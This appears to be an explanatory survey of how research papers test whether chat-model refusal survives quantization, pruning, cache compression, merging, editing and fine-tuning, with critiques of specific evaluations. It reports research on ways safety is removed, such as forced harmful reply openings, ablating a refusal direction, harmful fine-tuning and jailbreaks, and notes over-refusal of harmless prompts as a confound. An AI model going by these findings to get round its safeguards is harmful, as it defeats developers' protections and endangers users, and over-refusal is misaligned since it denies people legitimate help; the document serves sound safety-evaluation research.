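# How Methods Papers Measure Whether a Model's Safety Survives Compression, Merging and Editing

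## The interventions, and what it means for safety to survive them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies that build chat models train them to decline requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. Many of these companies publish the weights, and other people then change them. They round the weights so that the model fits on a laptop, delete some of them, merge several models into one, or overwrite an outdated fact. Each of these is an intervention, meaning a change to a finished model for a purpose other than safety. The model before the change is the original, and the model after it is the modified model.

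Papers that propose interventions usually test whether the modified model still does well on knowledge and reasoning. Those tests don't show whether it still refuses what the original refused, and how models learn to refuse gives good reason to think it might not.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then collect example replies, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. Preference optimization, which often comes next, takes two replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for instance, the model answers each harmful prompt three times, and when it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred reply. In reinforcement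 learning (RL), usually the last stage, the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tracked refusal through these stages in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. SFT cut that rate to 3.0%, preference optimization raised it, and RL lowered it again to 3.9%. So nearly all of the refusal came from SFT, and the developer's own later training weakened it slightly.

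A reply can also be safe without being a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. An unsafe answer receives zero reward, however useful it is, but a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still receive a high one. If safety were measured only by counting refusals, that general answer would be counted as a failure.

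Much of what safety training changes is at the very start of the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the base model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a sentence with that opening. Conversely, as they forced aligned chat models to begin with more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

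Qi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples in which a refusal begins halfway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't write that kind, and in RL, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful continuation that the reward would punish. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal is concentrated on early tokens and fades later in the reply. Training can change the depth, though. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

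This is why small changes to the weights can matter. Suppose that, after a borderline request, the original model gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.52 and "Sure" 0.48, and that it always picks the more likely word. A weight change that moves 0.05 from the refusing word to "Sure" changes the entire reply from refusal to compliance. It can equally change a different reply from compliance to refusal, so there is no reason to expect every intervention to make every model less safe.

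A second finding concerns the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in this space largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models. Removing that direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

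Later work complicates this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 prompt sets, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found that the directions differed clearly. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, making it refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be separable. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), a model can still register a request as harmful when a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around refusal, has suppressed the refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three different methods to train three model families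 to refuse, and found that the method changed which internal components produced the refusals.

This evidence suggests that refusal can depend on a small part of what the network computes. An intervention could then disturb that part while leaving the average quality of the text about the same. The evidence does not show that safety as a whole is a separate filter added to the model, an inference that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against.

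### What each intervention does

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Chat models usually come with 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Pruning sets some weights to zero so that hardware can skip them or the saved file can omit them. In the table, quantization rounds four weights to multiples of 0.2, and pruning sets the two smallest of the same four to zero.

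| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.07 | −0.44 |
| Quantized, W′ | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Error, W′ − W | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Pruned, W′ | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| Error, W′ − W | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Real quantizers fit a separate grid to each small block of weights by giving the block its own scaling factor. They differ in how they choose the rounded values. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for large activations before it rounds. Both need calibration data, which is sample text run through the model to find which rounding errors harm the model. GGUF is a file format used by llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) notes that most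 llama.cpp deployments use quantized GGUF files. The format supports several families of quantization. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes the older ones as working on blocks of 32 weights, and the newer "K-quants" as working on blocks of 256 with smaller blocks inside.

The label "4-bit" is not enough to identify a modified model. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) built round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ copies that all took 4.5 bits per weight, but each method leaves its own pattern of errors. Kaya concludes that one has to compare each build with its own original.

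Pruning changes the weights W to W′ = M ⊙ W, where M is a mask of ones and zeros and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The simplest rule deletes the smallest weights, as in the table; others use calibration data to estimate which weights can be removed with little effect on the model. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the weights responsible for safety are few and largely separate from those responsible for general usefulness. If so, a pruning rule based only on usefulness would not specifically protect the safety weights.

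Key-value (KV) cache compression does not change the weights, so the "modified model" is the same model run under different conditions. While a model reads a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and uses them each time it writes a new token. This store grows with the length of the text, and for long documents it takes up most of the computing resources. Compression keeps only some of the entries. In the main experiment of *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model kept the first four tokens and the last 30%, so it would lose roughly tokens 5 to 1,400 of a 2,000-token prompt. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes how this could weaken refusal: if the wording of a jailbreak attracts most of the model's attention, a method that keeps only the tokens with the most attention may discard the harmful request itself, leaving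 later layers with too little evidence to trigger a refusal.

Merging combines several models without further training. One starts from a model with weights θ_base and a version of it that somebody has fine-tuned for a skill such as mathematics. The difference between them is the task vector:

τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

The merged model adds one or more task vectors back, each with a coefficient λ that sets its strength:

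θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Suppose a weight is 0.31 in the base, 0.35 in the mathematics model and 0.28 in a coding model. The task vectors at that position are +0.04 and −0.03, so with both coefficients at 0.5 the merged weight is 0.315. This simple version is called task arithmetic. TIES trims small changes and resolves conflicts in sign before merging, and DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the models need a common ancestor because fine-tuning moves weights only a short way, which keeps the descendants close enough to average, whereas the hidden units of unrelated networks do not line up. In merging papers, "base" can mean a finished chat model that already refuses harmful requests, as it does in the work of Ma and colleagues, and that chat model is then the original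 against which safety should be compared.

Knowledge editing changes single facts, such as who holds an office. Editing methods treat certain weight matrices as a lookup table in which a key k (the subject and the relation) retrieves a value v (the object), so that Wk = v. They then compute a small change Δ so that (W + Δ)k gives the new answer. ROME finds the middle layers that store a fact and makes one minimal edit there. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) first applies a projection P to the change so that it has no effect on a set of keys K₀ representing knowledge to preserve (ΔP K₀ = 0).

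That is nearly a guarantee for the keys in K₀, although in practice the projection ignores very small components. But K₀ typically comes from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover how the model responds to a request for help with a crime. The usual check on side effects, called specificity, has the same limit. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) defines it as the share of neighbouring prompts, outside the scope of the edit, on which the model's prediction stays the same.

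Fine-tuning differs from all of these because it continues training on new examples, which pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour, while rounding has no such target. Fine-tuning can therefore do damage quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six update steps raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. That result doesn't indicate the likely effect of making a 4-bit copy. The fine-tuning literature is still informative because task vectors come from fine-tuning, and because researchers test fine-tuned and quantized models with the same prompts and the same ways of labelling replies, so a flaw found in a test of fine-tuned models is usually a flaw for quantized models as well.

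### Retained safety and absolute safety

The most common measure of safety is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers as asked. Many papers call this the attack success rate (ASR), even when there is no attack. Qi and colleagues use that name only for tests with an attack and say "harmfulness rate" otherwise, but Ma and colleagues report a "static ASR" for unmodified harmful prompts. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. The two rates don't always add up to 100%, because a reply can also be gibberish, miss the point or be a safe partial answer of the kind OpenAI now trains for.

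Safety retention is a comparison between two models. A modified model has retained its safety if it behaves no less safely than its own original, within a margin stated in advance. With the harmful-compliance rate as the measure, the quantity of interest is

shift = rate of the modified model − rate of the original

and the claim of retention is that this shift is no larger than the margin. Absolute safety is just the modified model's own rate.

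How safe a model is after an intervention can be unrelated to how much safety it lost. Ma and colleagues measured static rates of 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An intervention that left the Mistral model at 48% would have preserved its safety perfectly, but the model would still answer nearly half of the harmful prompts. An intervention that raised the Llama model from 17% to 30% would have done real damage, but that model would still be much safer than the Mistral one. The absolute rate is useful for choosing a model to deploy, while judging a compression method requires the change in rate, which can only be found by measuring the original model too.

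If the original model is already unsafe, safety retention is easy to show because the model has little to lose. A broken modified model can also look very safe, because a model that produces nonsense doesn't comply with harmful requests. Ma and colleagues therefore report a capability score next to every safety score.

### From one score to "safety is preserved"

A paper on pruning might report that the pruned model refused 98 of 100 harmful prompts and conclude that pruning preserves safety. That conclusion requires a comparison with the original model's score on the same prompts. If the original also refused 98, the conclusion still depends on several other assumptions, each of which can be false even when the scores are accurate.

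The hundred prompts have to represent the harmful requests people might send. If they are blunt and well known, both models may refuse them easily but differ on less obvious ones. Kaya found that a 4-bit copy matched its original on one set of prompts, where the opening of the reply was forced, but behaved quite differently on another set, where it was not.

A scorer then decides which replies count as refusals. It may be a list of stock phrases, a trained classifier, a language model with written instructions, or a person. Chen and colleagues scored the same replies with a phrase list and a classifier. After cache compression, the refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% by the phrase list but stayed at about 99% by the classifier. When a person checked the disagreements, the classifier was nearly always right, so the apparent loss of safety was mostly a change of wording. A scorer can also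 miss a real loss, for example when a reply opens with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway.

The result also depends on how hard the test tries to get a harmful answer. A prompt sent once, as written, tests the opening refusal, which Qi and colleagues found to be shallow. People who want a harmful answer rephrase and try again. Ma and colleagues describe merged models that look equally safe on plain prompts but differ greatly under attack, and they report that the weakness is often already present in the original model.

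Most refusal tests also cover a narrow range of harms, mainly requests for dangerous instructions in English, while "safety" in a paper's conclusion may also include privacy, biased treatment, other languages, or what a model does when it can run software. One kind of refusal can fail while another survives. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing the direction behind safety refusals left much of the other kinds of refusal intact. The risk is greatest for a held-out harm, meaning one that nobody used to design, calibrate or tune the intervention.

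Finally, a hundred prompts are only a sample. If a model gives harmful answers to two of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%, so two models with the same score could have true rates several percentage points apart.

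## What the papers themselves report about safety

Researchers who propose an intervention publish the tests they ran on the modified model. They choose these tests largely by the custom in their part of the field, and in several parts researchers do not customarily test safety.

### What each kind of paper measures

Papers on quantization mainly report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and accuracy on standard benchmarks. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) describe the papers that introduced GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, in this way. Similarly, according to *AnchorKV*, designers of cache compression methods aim to keep accuracy on long documents, and few people have looked at how compression affects safety.

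Al Hakim and colleagues ran safety tests on several quantizers and found that the results depended on the test. AWQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful-compliance rate on HEx-PHI from 9.7% to 9.0%, so a paper using only that test would have reported a slightly safer model. On MultiJail, a set of harmful instructions in several languages, the share of safe replies fell by 2.6 percentage points in English, 5.6 in Korean and 7.2 in Arabic. Some of that fall could come from nonsensical replies rather than harmful ones, because the scorer labeled invalid replies separately, but HEx-PHI did not reveal the change at all.

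Editing papers have the most standardized set of metrics. Fang and colleagues report five for AlphaEdit. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new fact when asked directly, and generalization is how often it does so when the question is rephrased. Specificity measures whether neighbouring facts stay the same. Fluency falls when the model's text becomes repetitive, and consistency compares what the model writes about the edited subject with a reference text. They also test general language understanding, but none of these tests involves a harmful request.

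The scores give some reason to want a safety test. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, specificity had dropped from 89.5 to 51.6 with the older method MEMIT and to 67.9 with AlphaEdit, the best of the methods compared. So even AlphaEdit changed many answers that nobody meant to change. Fang and colleagues report a margin of error for nearly every score, so a lack of statistical care can't explain the missing safety test.

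Sugawara and Okada (2026) still follow this custom in *FedAlphaEdit*, which proposes a way for hospitals or financial firms to combine their private edits in one shared model. They measure edit success, specificity and how far the combined change strays outside the directions that AlphaEdit allows. They also split 5,000 edits among ten parties, each of which obeyed AlphaEdit's constraint almost perfectly, and combined the results with an existing merging rule. Edit success fell from 97.1% to 79.7% and specificity from 64.4% to 60.2%. A guarantee of this type can therefore hold for each party's edits but fail when they are combined.

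Many experiments in editing papers use old models such as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were never trained to refuse requests and so have no safety behavior to lose. This is a partial excuse for not reporting on safety, but it doesn't apply to edits of a modern chat model.

Merging papers usually report scores on the tasks that the merged model should have inherited, and some count safety as one of those tasks. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five specialists from each of eight Llama and Gemma models, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. It then merged each set of five using eight methods. Its safety tests are broader than most, with three sets of harmful prompts and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them. *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) also includes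 safety as a domain with its own specialist, alongside code, mathematics and multilingual skill.

This treatment answers a different question from whether safety survived. He and colleagues' main score is

normalized performance = average over the five skills of (merged model's score ÷ specialist's score)

Suppose a chat model refuses 90% of harmful prompts, its safety specialist refuses 99% and the merged model refuses 85%. The safety term is 85 ÷ 99 = 0.86, which looks respectable but doesn't show the five-point drop from the chat model. He and colleagues do plot the starting models' scores before merging, but that line is also an average over all five skills, so higher mathematics scores can mask a drop in refusals. The approach makes more sense for the four starting models that had no chat training, because safety is a new skill for them.

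### Eleven papers side by side

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) and *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) also use merging to repair safety after fine-tuning. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merges a chat model with its base model for a purpose unrelated to safety.

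There seems to be no published systematic count of how often papers on compression, merging and editing test safety, or how they test it. The table is only an illustration and can't replace such a count. Its eleven papers, most from 2025 and 2026, were chosen to show contrasting practices, and the selection favors methods that claim to protect safety. It includes no pruning papers. A dash means the main evaluation has no such test, and the last column covers only safety results.

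| Paper and intervention | Harmful prompts (number) | Scorer | Jailbreak test | Over-refusal test | Other harms | Repeats or intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant (three papers): quantization | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Al Hakim and colleagues: quantization with protected weights | Do-Not-Answer (939), HEx-PHI, MultiJail | Two classifiers and a language model | Varied sampling settings on HEx-PHI | — | Social bias; a safety quiz; Korean and Arabic | Three seeds on two sets |
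| *AnchorKV*: cache compression with a safety penalty | AdvBench | Not named beside the headline result | AdvPrompter, before and after compression | — | — | Ten seeds |
| Djuhera and colleagues: merging to repair fine-tuning | DirectHarm (400), HEx-PHI | Llama Guard 3, checked with ShieldGemma | — | — | — | — |
| Farn and colleagues: merging to repair fine-tuning | AdvBench (520), HEx-PHI (330) | WildGuard | — | — | — | Average of three training runs |
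| Hu and colleagues: merging chat and base models | — | Benchmark scores | — | — | Toxicity (ToxiGen); hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | — |
| He and colleagues: merging specialists | WildGuardTest (1,730), HarmBench (410) | Share of prompts refused | DoAnythingNow (about 15,000 fixed prompts) | XSTest (450) | — | — |
| Fang and colleagues: editing | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Sugawara and Okada: merging of edits | — | — | — | — | — | — |

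Fewer papers report an over-refusal test than any other test in the table. This matters most for papers that aim to improve safety, because the easiest way to lower a harmful-compliance rate is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

### Methods built to protect safety

Djuhera and colleagues start from a chat model that somebody has fine-tuned on mathematics or medical questions, which weakens its refusals. They also fine-tune a second copy on examples of safe replies. Both copies use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction ΔW for each chosen layer. For each layer they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's,

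V = W_chat − W_base

and treat V as the direction in which safety training moved that layer. They project the fine-tuned correction ΔW_f onto this direction and compute the cosine similarity between the correction and its projection, which is close to 1 when the two point the same way. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, they blend in the safe copy's correction ΔW_s:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s

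Layers above the threshold stay unchanged. For models fine-tuned on mathematics, the table shows the share of replies to DirectHarm prompts that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
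| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% |

These results are good evidence that SafeMERGE repairs much of the damage. A drop from 27.8% to 7.5% on 400 prompts is far too large to be chance. Djuhera and colleagues also rescored the replies with a second classifier, ShieldGemma, and found the same trends, so the effect is less likely to be a quirk of Llama Guard.

The comparison with the original models is harder to interpret. Llama-2 ended 2.5 points worse than its original. If the two scores are treated as independent samples of 400, the 95% margin on that difference is about 3.4 points either way, so the data are consistent with both a full recovery and a doubling of the original rate. The other three models ended up safer than their originals, which is unsurprising because the method adds new safety training. Without an over-refusal test, though, it's unclear whether they got better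 at recognizing harm or just refuse more often in general.

The scores may also make the models look slightly safer than they are. Djuhera and colleagues trained safe copies on four different amounts of data and kept the safest, and they report DirectHarm and HEx-PHI scores for that choice. Their plots for choosing τ and α also use DirectHarm. So the prompts used to test the final models had already helped to select them. The rival methods got some of the same benefit, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

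Farn and colleagues avoid that problem. Their method is simpler, a weighted average of the chat model before and after fine-tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_chat + λθ_finetuned

The paper tests merging on three models and four tasks, with three random seeds for each fine-tuning run, and scores responses with the safety classifier WildGuard. It chooses the merging coefficient λ, from values between 0.1 and 0.9, by performance on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task, so the harmful prompts play no part in the choice. Merging often brought the harmful-compliance rate close to that of the original chat model.

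They say they left out jailbreaks because they study the safety a model forgets during ordinary fine-tuning, and because jailbreak tests need separate prompting methods and attack pipelines. They leave jailbreaks to future work. Djuhera and colleagues give the same two reasons in nearly the same words, which suggests that researchers who reuse an evaluation also keep its limits.

The first reason, that forgetting and resistance to attack are separate subjects, doesn't hold if fine-tuning can weaken a refusal without removing it. Ma and colleagues found merged models whose differences appeared only under attack. Farn and colleagues have good evidence that merging restores refusal of direct requests, but that evidence doesn't establish their broader conclusion that merging preserves safety.

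Al Hakim and colleagues' repair for quantization raises a different puzzle. They score each weight by how strongly it affects safety and fairness compared with general ability, keep the top 60% at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. That averages 11.2 bits per weight, so the comparison with plain AWQ is between models of very different sizes. (They also tried protecting only 20%, or 6.4 bits on average, and kept much of the gain on the sets they tested.)

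On Arabic MultiJail prompts, the original Llama-3.1 model gave safe replies 31.9% of the time, the plain AWQ copy 24.7%, and the protected copy 89.1%. Keeping weights at full precision can't explain why the protected copy beat the original, which has every weight at full precision. Something else changed in the model. It may now refuse far more often, but none of the four safety sets tests for over-refusal. An unexplained 57-point gain in safety over the original should worry readers almost as much as a loss of that size.

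### Is a merge at least as safe as its base model?

Hu and colleagues instead merge models to reduce the overconfidence that chat training causes. Chat-trained models state probabilities well above how often they are right. Mixing some of the base model back in partly corrects this and can also raise accuracy. A half-and-half merge of the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-12B scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the chat model.

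Merging a chat model with a base model could undo the chat model's safety training. Hu and colleagues checked for this with two benchmarks, neither of which tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about social groups, and WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, where a lower score counts as safer. Hu and colleagues conclude that any merge of a base and a chat model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", and argue that the merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public.

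| | Base | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, WMDP (lower is safer) | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen (higher is safer) | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP (lower is safer) | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

The paper's own results contradict the word "inherently". All nine Qwen merges tested scored below both parents on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored worse than both parents on WMDP. The gaps to the base model are small, at most 2.6 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Some of the gaps may therefore be noise, but there are still too many apparent exceptions to support a guarantee.

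Nor does the theory of merging provide such a guarantee. The hope would be that a model halfway between two others behaves somewhere between them. The nearest formal idea is linear mode connectivity, which Song and Zheng define as follows. Two models have it if, everywhere on the straight line between their weights, the loss (a measure of error on some data) stays below the worse parent's loss plus a small tolerance. They also give a bound for the midpoint of two trained models:

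loss(midpoint) − average loss of the parents ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Under this bound, the midpoint's loss can exceed the average of its parents' losses, and the possible excess grows with the distance between them. The bound also assumes that both models are near a minimum of that loss. A base model has never been trained on refusal, so there is no reason to think it is near a minimum of any loss that measures safety.

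A merged model's behavior can fall outside the range between its parents. Suppose a network outputs the product of its two weights. Parents with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both output 0, but their average, (1, 1), outputs 1. Hu and colleagues' main result depends on merges leaving this range, since their merged Gemma model beat both parents on MMLU-Pro. A merge can likewise be less safe than both parents. The gain in accuracy and the loss of safety may even be connected, because WMDP is a knowledge exam, and a merge that improves scores on knowledge exams in general could be expected to raise the WMDP score too.

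Comparing the merge with the base model makes some sense for a malicious user, who can download the base model today. It makes much less sense for a company that runs the chat model and is thinking of replacing it with a merge for better calibration. For that company, the relevant comparison is with the chat model, and the loss is large. At λ = 0.9, with only a tenth of the base model mixed in, ToxiGen scores fell by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen.

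Even for the malicious user, the merge differs from the base model because it follows instructions much better. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the Gemma base model scored 19%, the chat model 77% and the λ = 0.9 merge 76%. The merge has also lost most of the chat model's advantage on ToxiGen, and neither parent model has that combination.

The ToxiGen scores call for some caution because the Gemma base model and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2. It seems more likely that each model gave the same answer to every question than that all four were equally toxic. Hu and colleagues warn that any merge needs thorough safety testing before deployment, and that warning is sounder than the argument about a safety floor.

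### Why the results don't add up across papers

Each paper runs only a few tests, and the papers differ in too many ways for their results to be combined. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares two widely cited methods, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, that both change LoRA fine-tuning to protect safety. The papers that introduced them use different harmful questions and different models to score the replies. They also fine-tune different layers, with different learning rates and for different lengths of time. If one paper reports a lower harmful-compliance rate than the other, the reader can't tell whether the method, the questions, the scorer or the training caused the difference.

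The length of training alone can change how much safety a model loses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on several tasks with checkable answers and tested safety after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first pass or two and then recovered, and by the end both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before. Farn and colleagues report results for most of their models after 500 steps, which is less than half a pass. Djuhera and colleagues train for six passes on mathematics and two on medical questions. The repairs in these last two papers therefore start from damage at different points in the decline and recovery.

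Safety scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same prompt set. Djuhera and colleagues and Al Hakim and colleagues both tested the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, but with different scorers and sampling settings. Djuhera and colleagues measured a harmful-compliance rate of 7.9%, and Al Hakim and colleagues measured 9.7%. This 1.8-point gap comes entirely from differences in measurement, and it is larger than the effect Al Hakim and colleagues found for either 4-bit method on that model. AWQ lowered the rate by 0.7 points, and GPTQ raised it by 1.3. Comparing the original model's score from one paper with the quantized model's score from the other would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two papers' methods.

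The usual remedy is for authors to rerun earlier methods themselves, with the same prompts and scorer for all. This works if the rerun is faithful. Djuhera and colleagues include Farn and colleagues' merge among their rivals under the name RESTA-Instruct, but the formula they print for it is

θ_merged = θ_finetuned + αθ_chat, with α = 0.5

The printed formula differs from Farn and colleagues' average. For a weight of 0.40 in the fine-tuned model and 0.38 in the chat model, their average at λ = 0.5 is 0.39, but the printed formula gives 0.59. A network whose weights had all grown by about half would probably behave very strangely, and the reported scores look normal, so the error may only be in the write-up. Still, the paper's conclusion that Farn and colleagues' method loses too much task performance depends on how closely the version it tested matches the original.

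### The case for short evaluations

One reasonable defence of the limited safety tests in these papers is that more thorough tests would take more work and money. The main results of *SafeMERGE* cover 52 versions of four models. At roughly 700 harmful prompts each, that means more than 35,000 replies to write and score. An attack that searches for a new jailbreak against every version could multiply the work many times over. Farn and colleagues chose a free classifier partly because scoring with a large commercial model was too expensive, and they acknowledge that theirs may misjudge subtle cases.

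Space is also limited. All three of the merging papers discussed at length above reach their conclusions by the fifth page. Hu and colleagues put their safety tests in an appendix, which is still better than leaving them out. Djuhera and colleagues defend their use of the same prompt sets as earlier papers by pointing out that it lets readers at least roughly compare the results.

The best defence of these papers is that many address a narrower question than whether a model is still safe. To find out which of five repair methods works best, a paper only needs to use the same prompts and scorer for all five, since a scorer that is somewhat too strict will usually be too strict with all of them. If an editing paper claims only that its method changes facts, leaving out safety results is not an error, but readers shouldn't take the omission as evidence that the edited model is still safe.

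These defences do not justify a broad claim in an abstract or conclusion. They also don't explain why the papers omit checks that would have taken little extra work. Adding XSTest's 250 safe prompts to the *SafeMERGE* evaluation would have increased the number of replies by about a third, and calculating a margin of error for the existing scores would have required no new replies.

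## Indirect evidence: quality scores and measurements inside the model

Short safety evaluations would matter less if an easier measurement could show that a modified model is still safe. Researchers already have quality scores for almost every modified model, and they can measure a model's activations as it processes a prompt, without generating and scoring a reply. To replace a safety test, either measurement would have to identify the models that have become less safe, including models nobody has tested yet.

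### Perplexity and broken text

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) made an early argument against relying on perplexity. They pruned and quantized Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a fine-tuned Llama-2, then tested the models for toxic text and social bias. When they pruned about half the weights, perplexity rose sharply but toxicity scores improved. With the simplest pruning rule, measured toxicity fell almost to zero because the output was nonsense, which the classifiers labeled harmless. Bias on question-answering tests, where the model chooses between social groups, mostly stayed level or got worse.

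Xu, Gupta and colleagues found that quantization left both quality and bias mostly unchanged. But they didn't test refusal, so their results don't show whether a quantized model can stop refusing harmful requests while still writing well.

### Models that write well and refuse less

Kadadekar (2026) examines that question in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Forty are GGUF versions at up to seven levels of precision, including the baselines, and eleven are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds. Kadadekar ran the same quality and safety tests on every build and compared it with the 16-bit version of its model or, where there was none, with the most precise version available.

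The main quality score is BERTScore, which measures how closely the words in a reply match those in a reference text in meaning. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. In a near-hidden danger, the refusal rate also falls by at least 10 points, but quality can fall by up to 5. Nine builds meet the first definition and one more meets the second.

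| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
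| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near) | GGUF, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on this list. Two of the other four, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught them.

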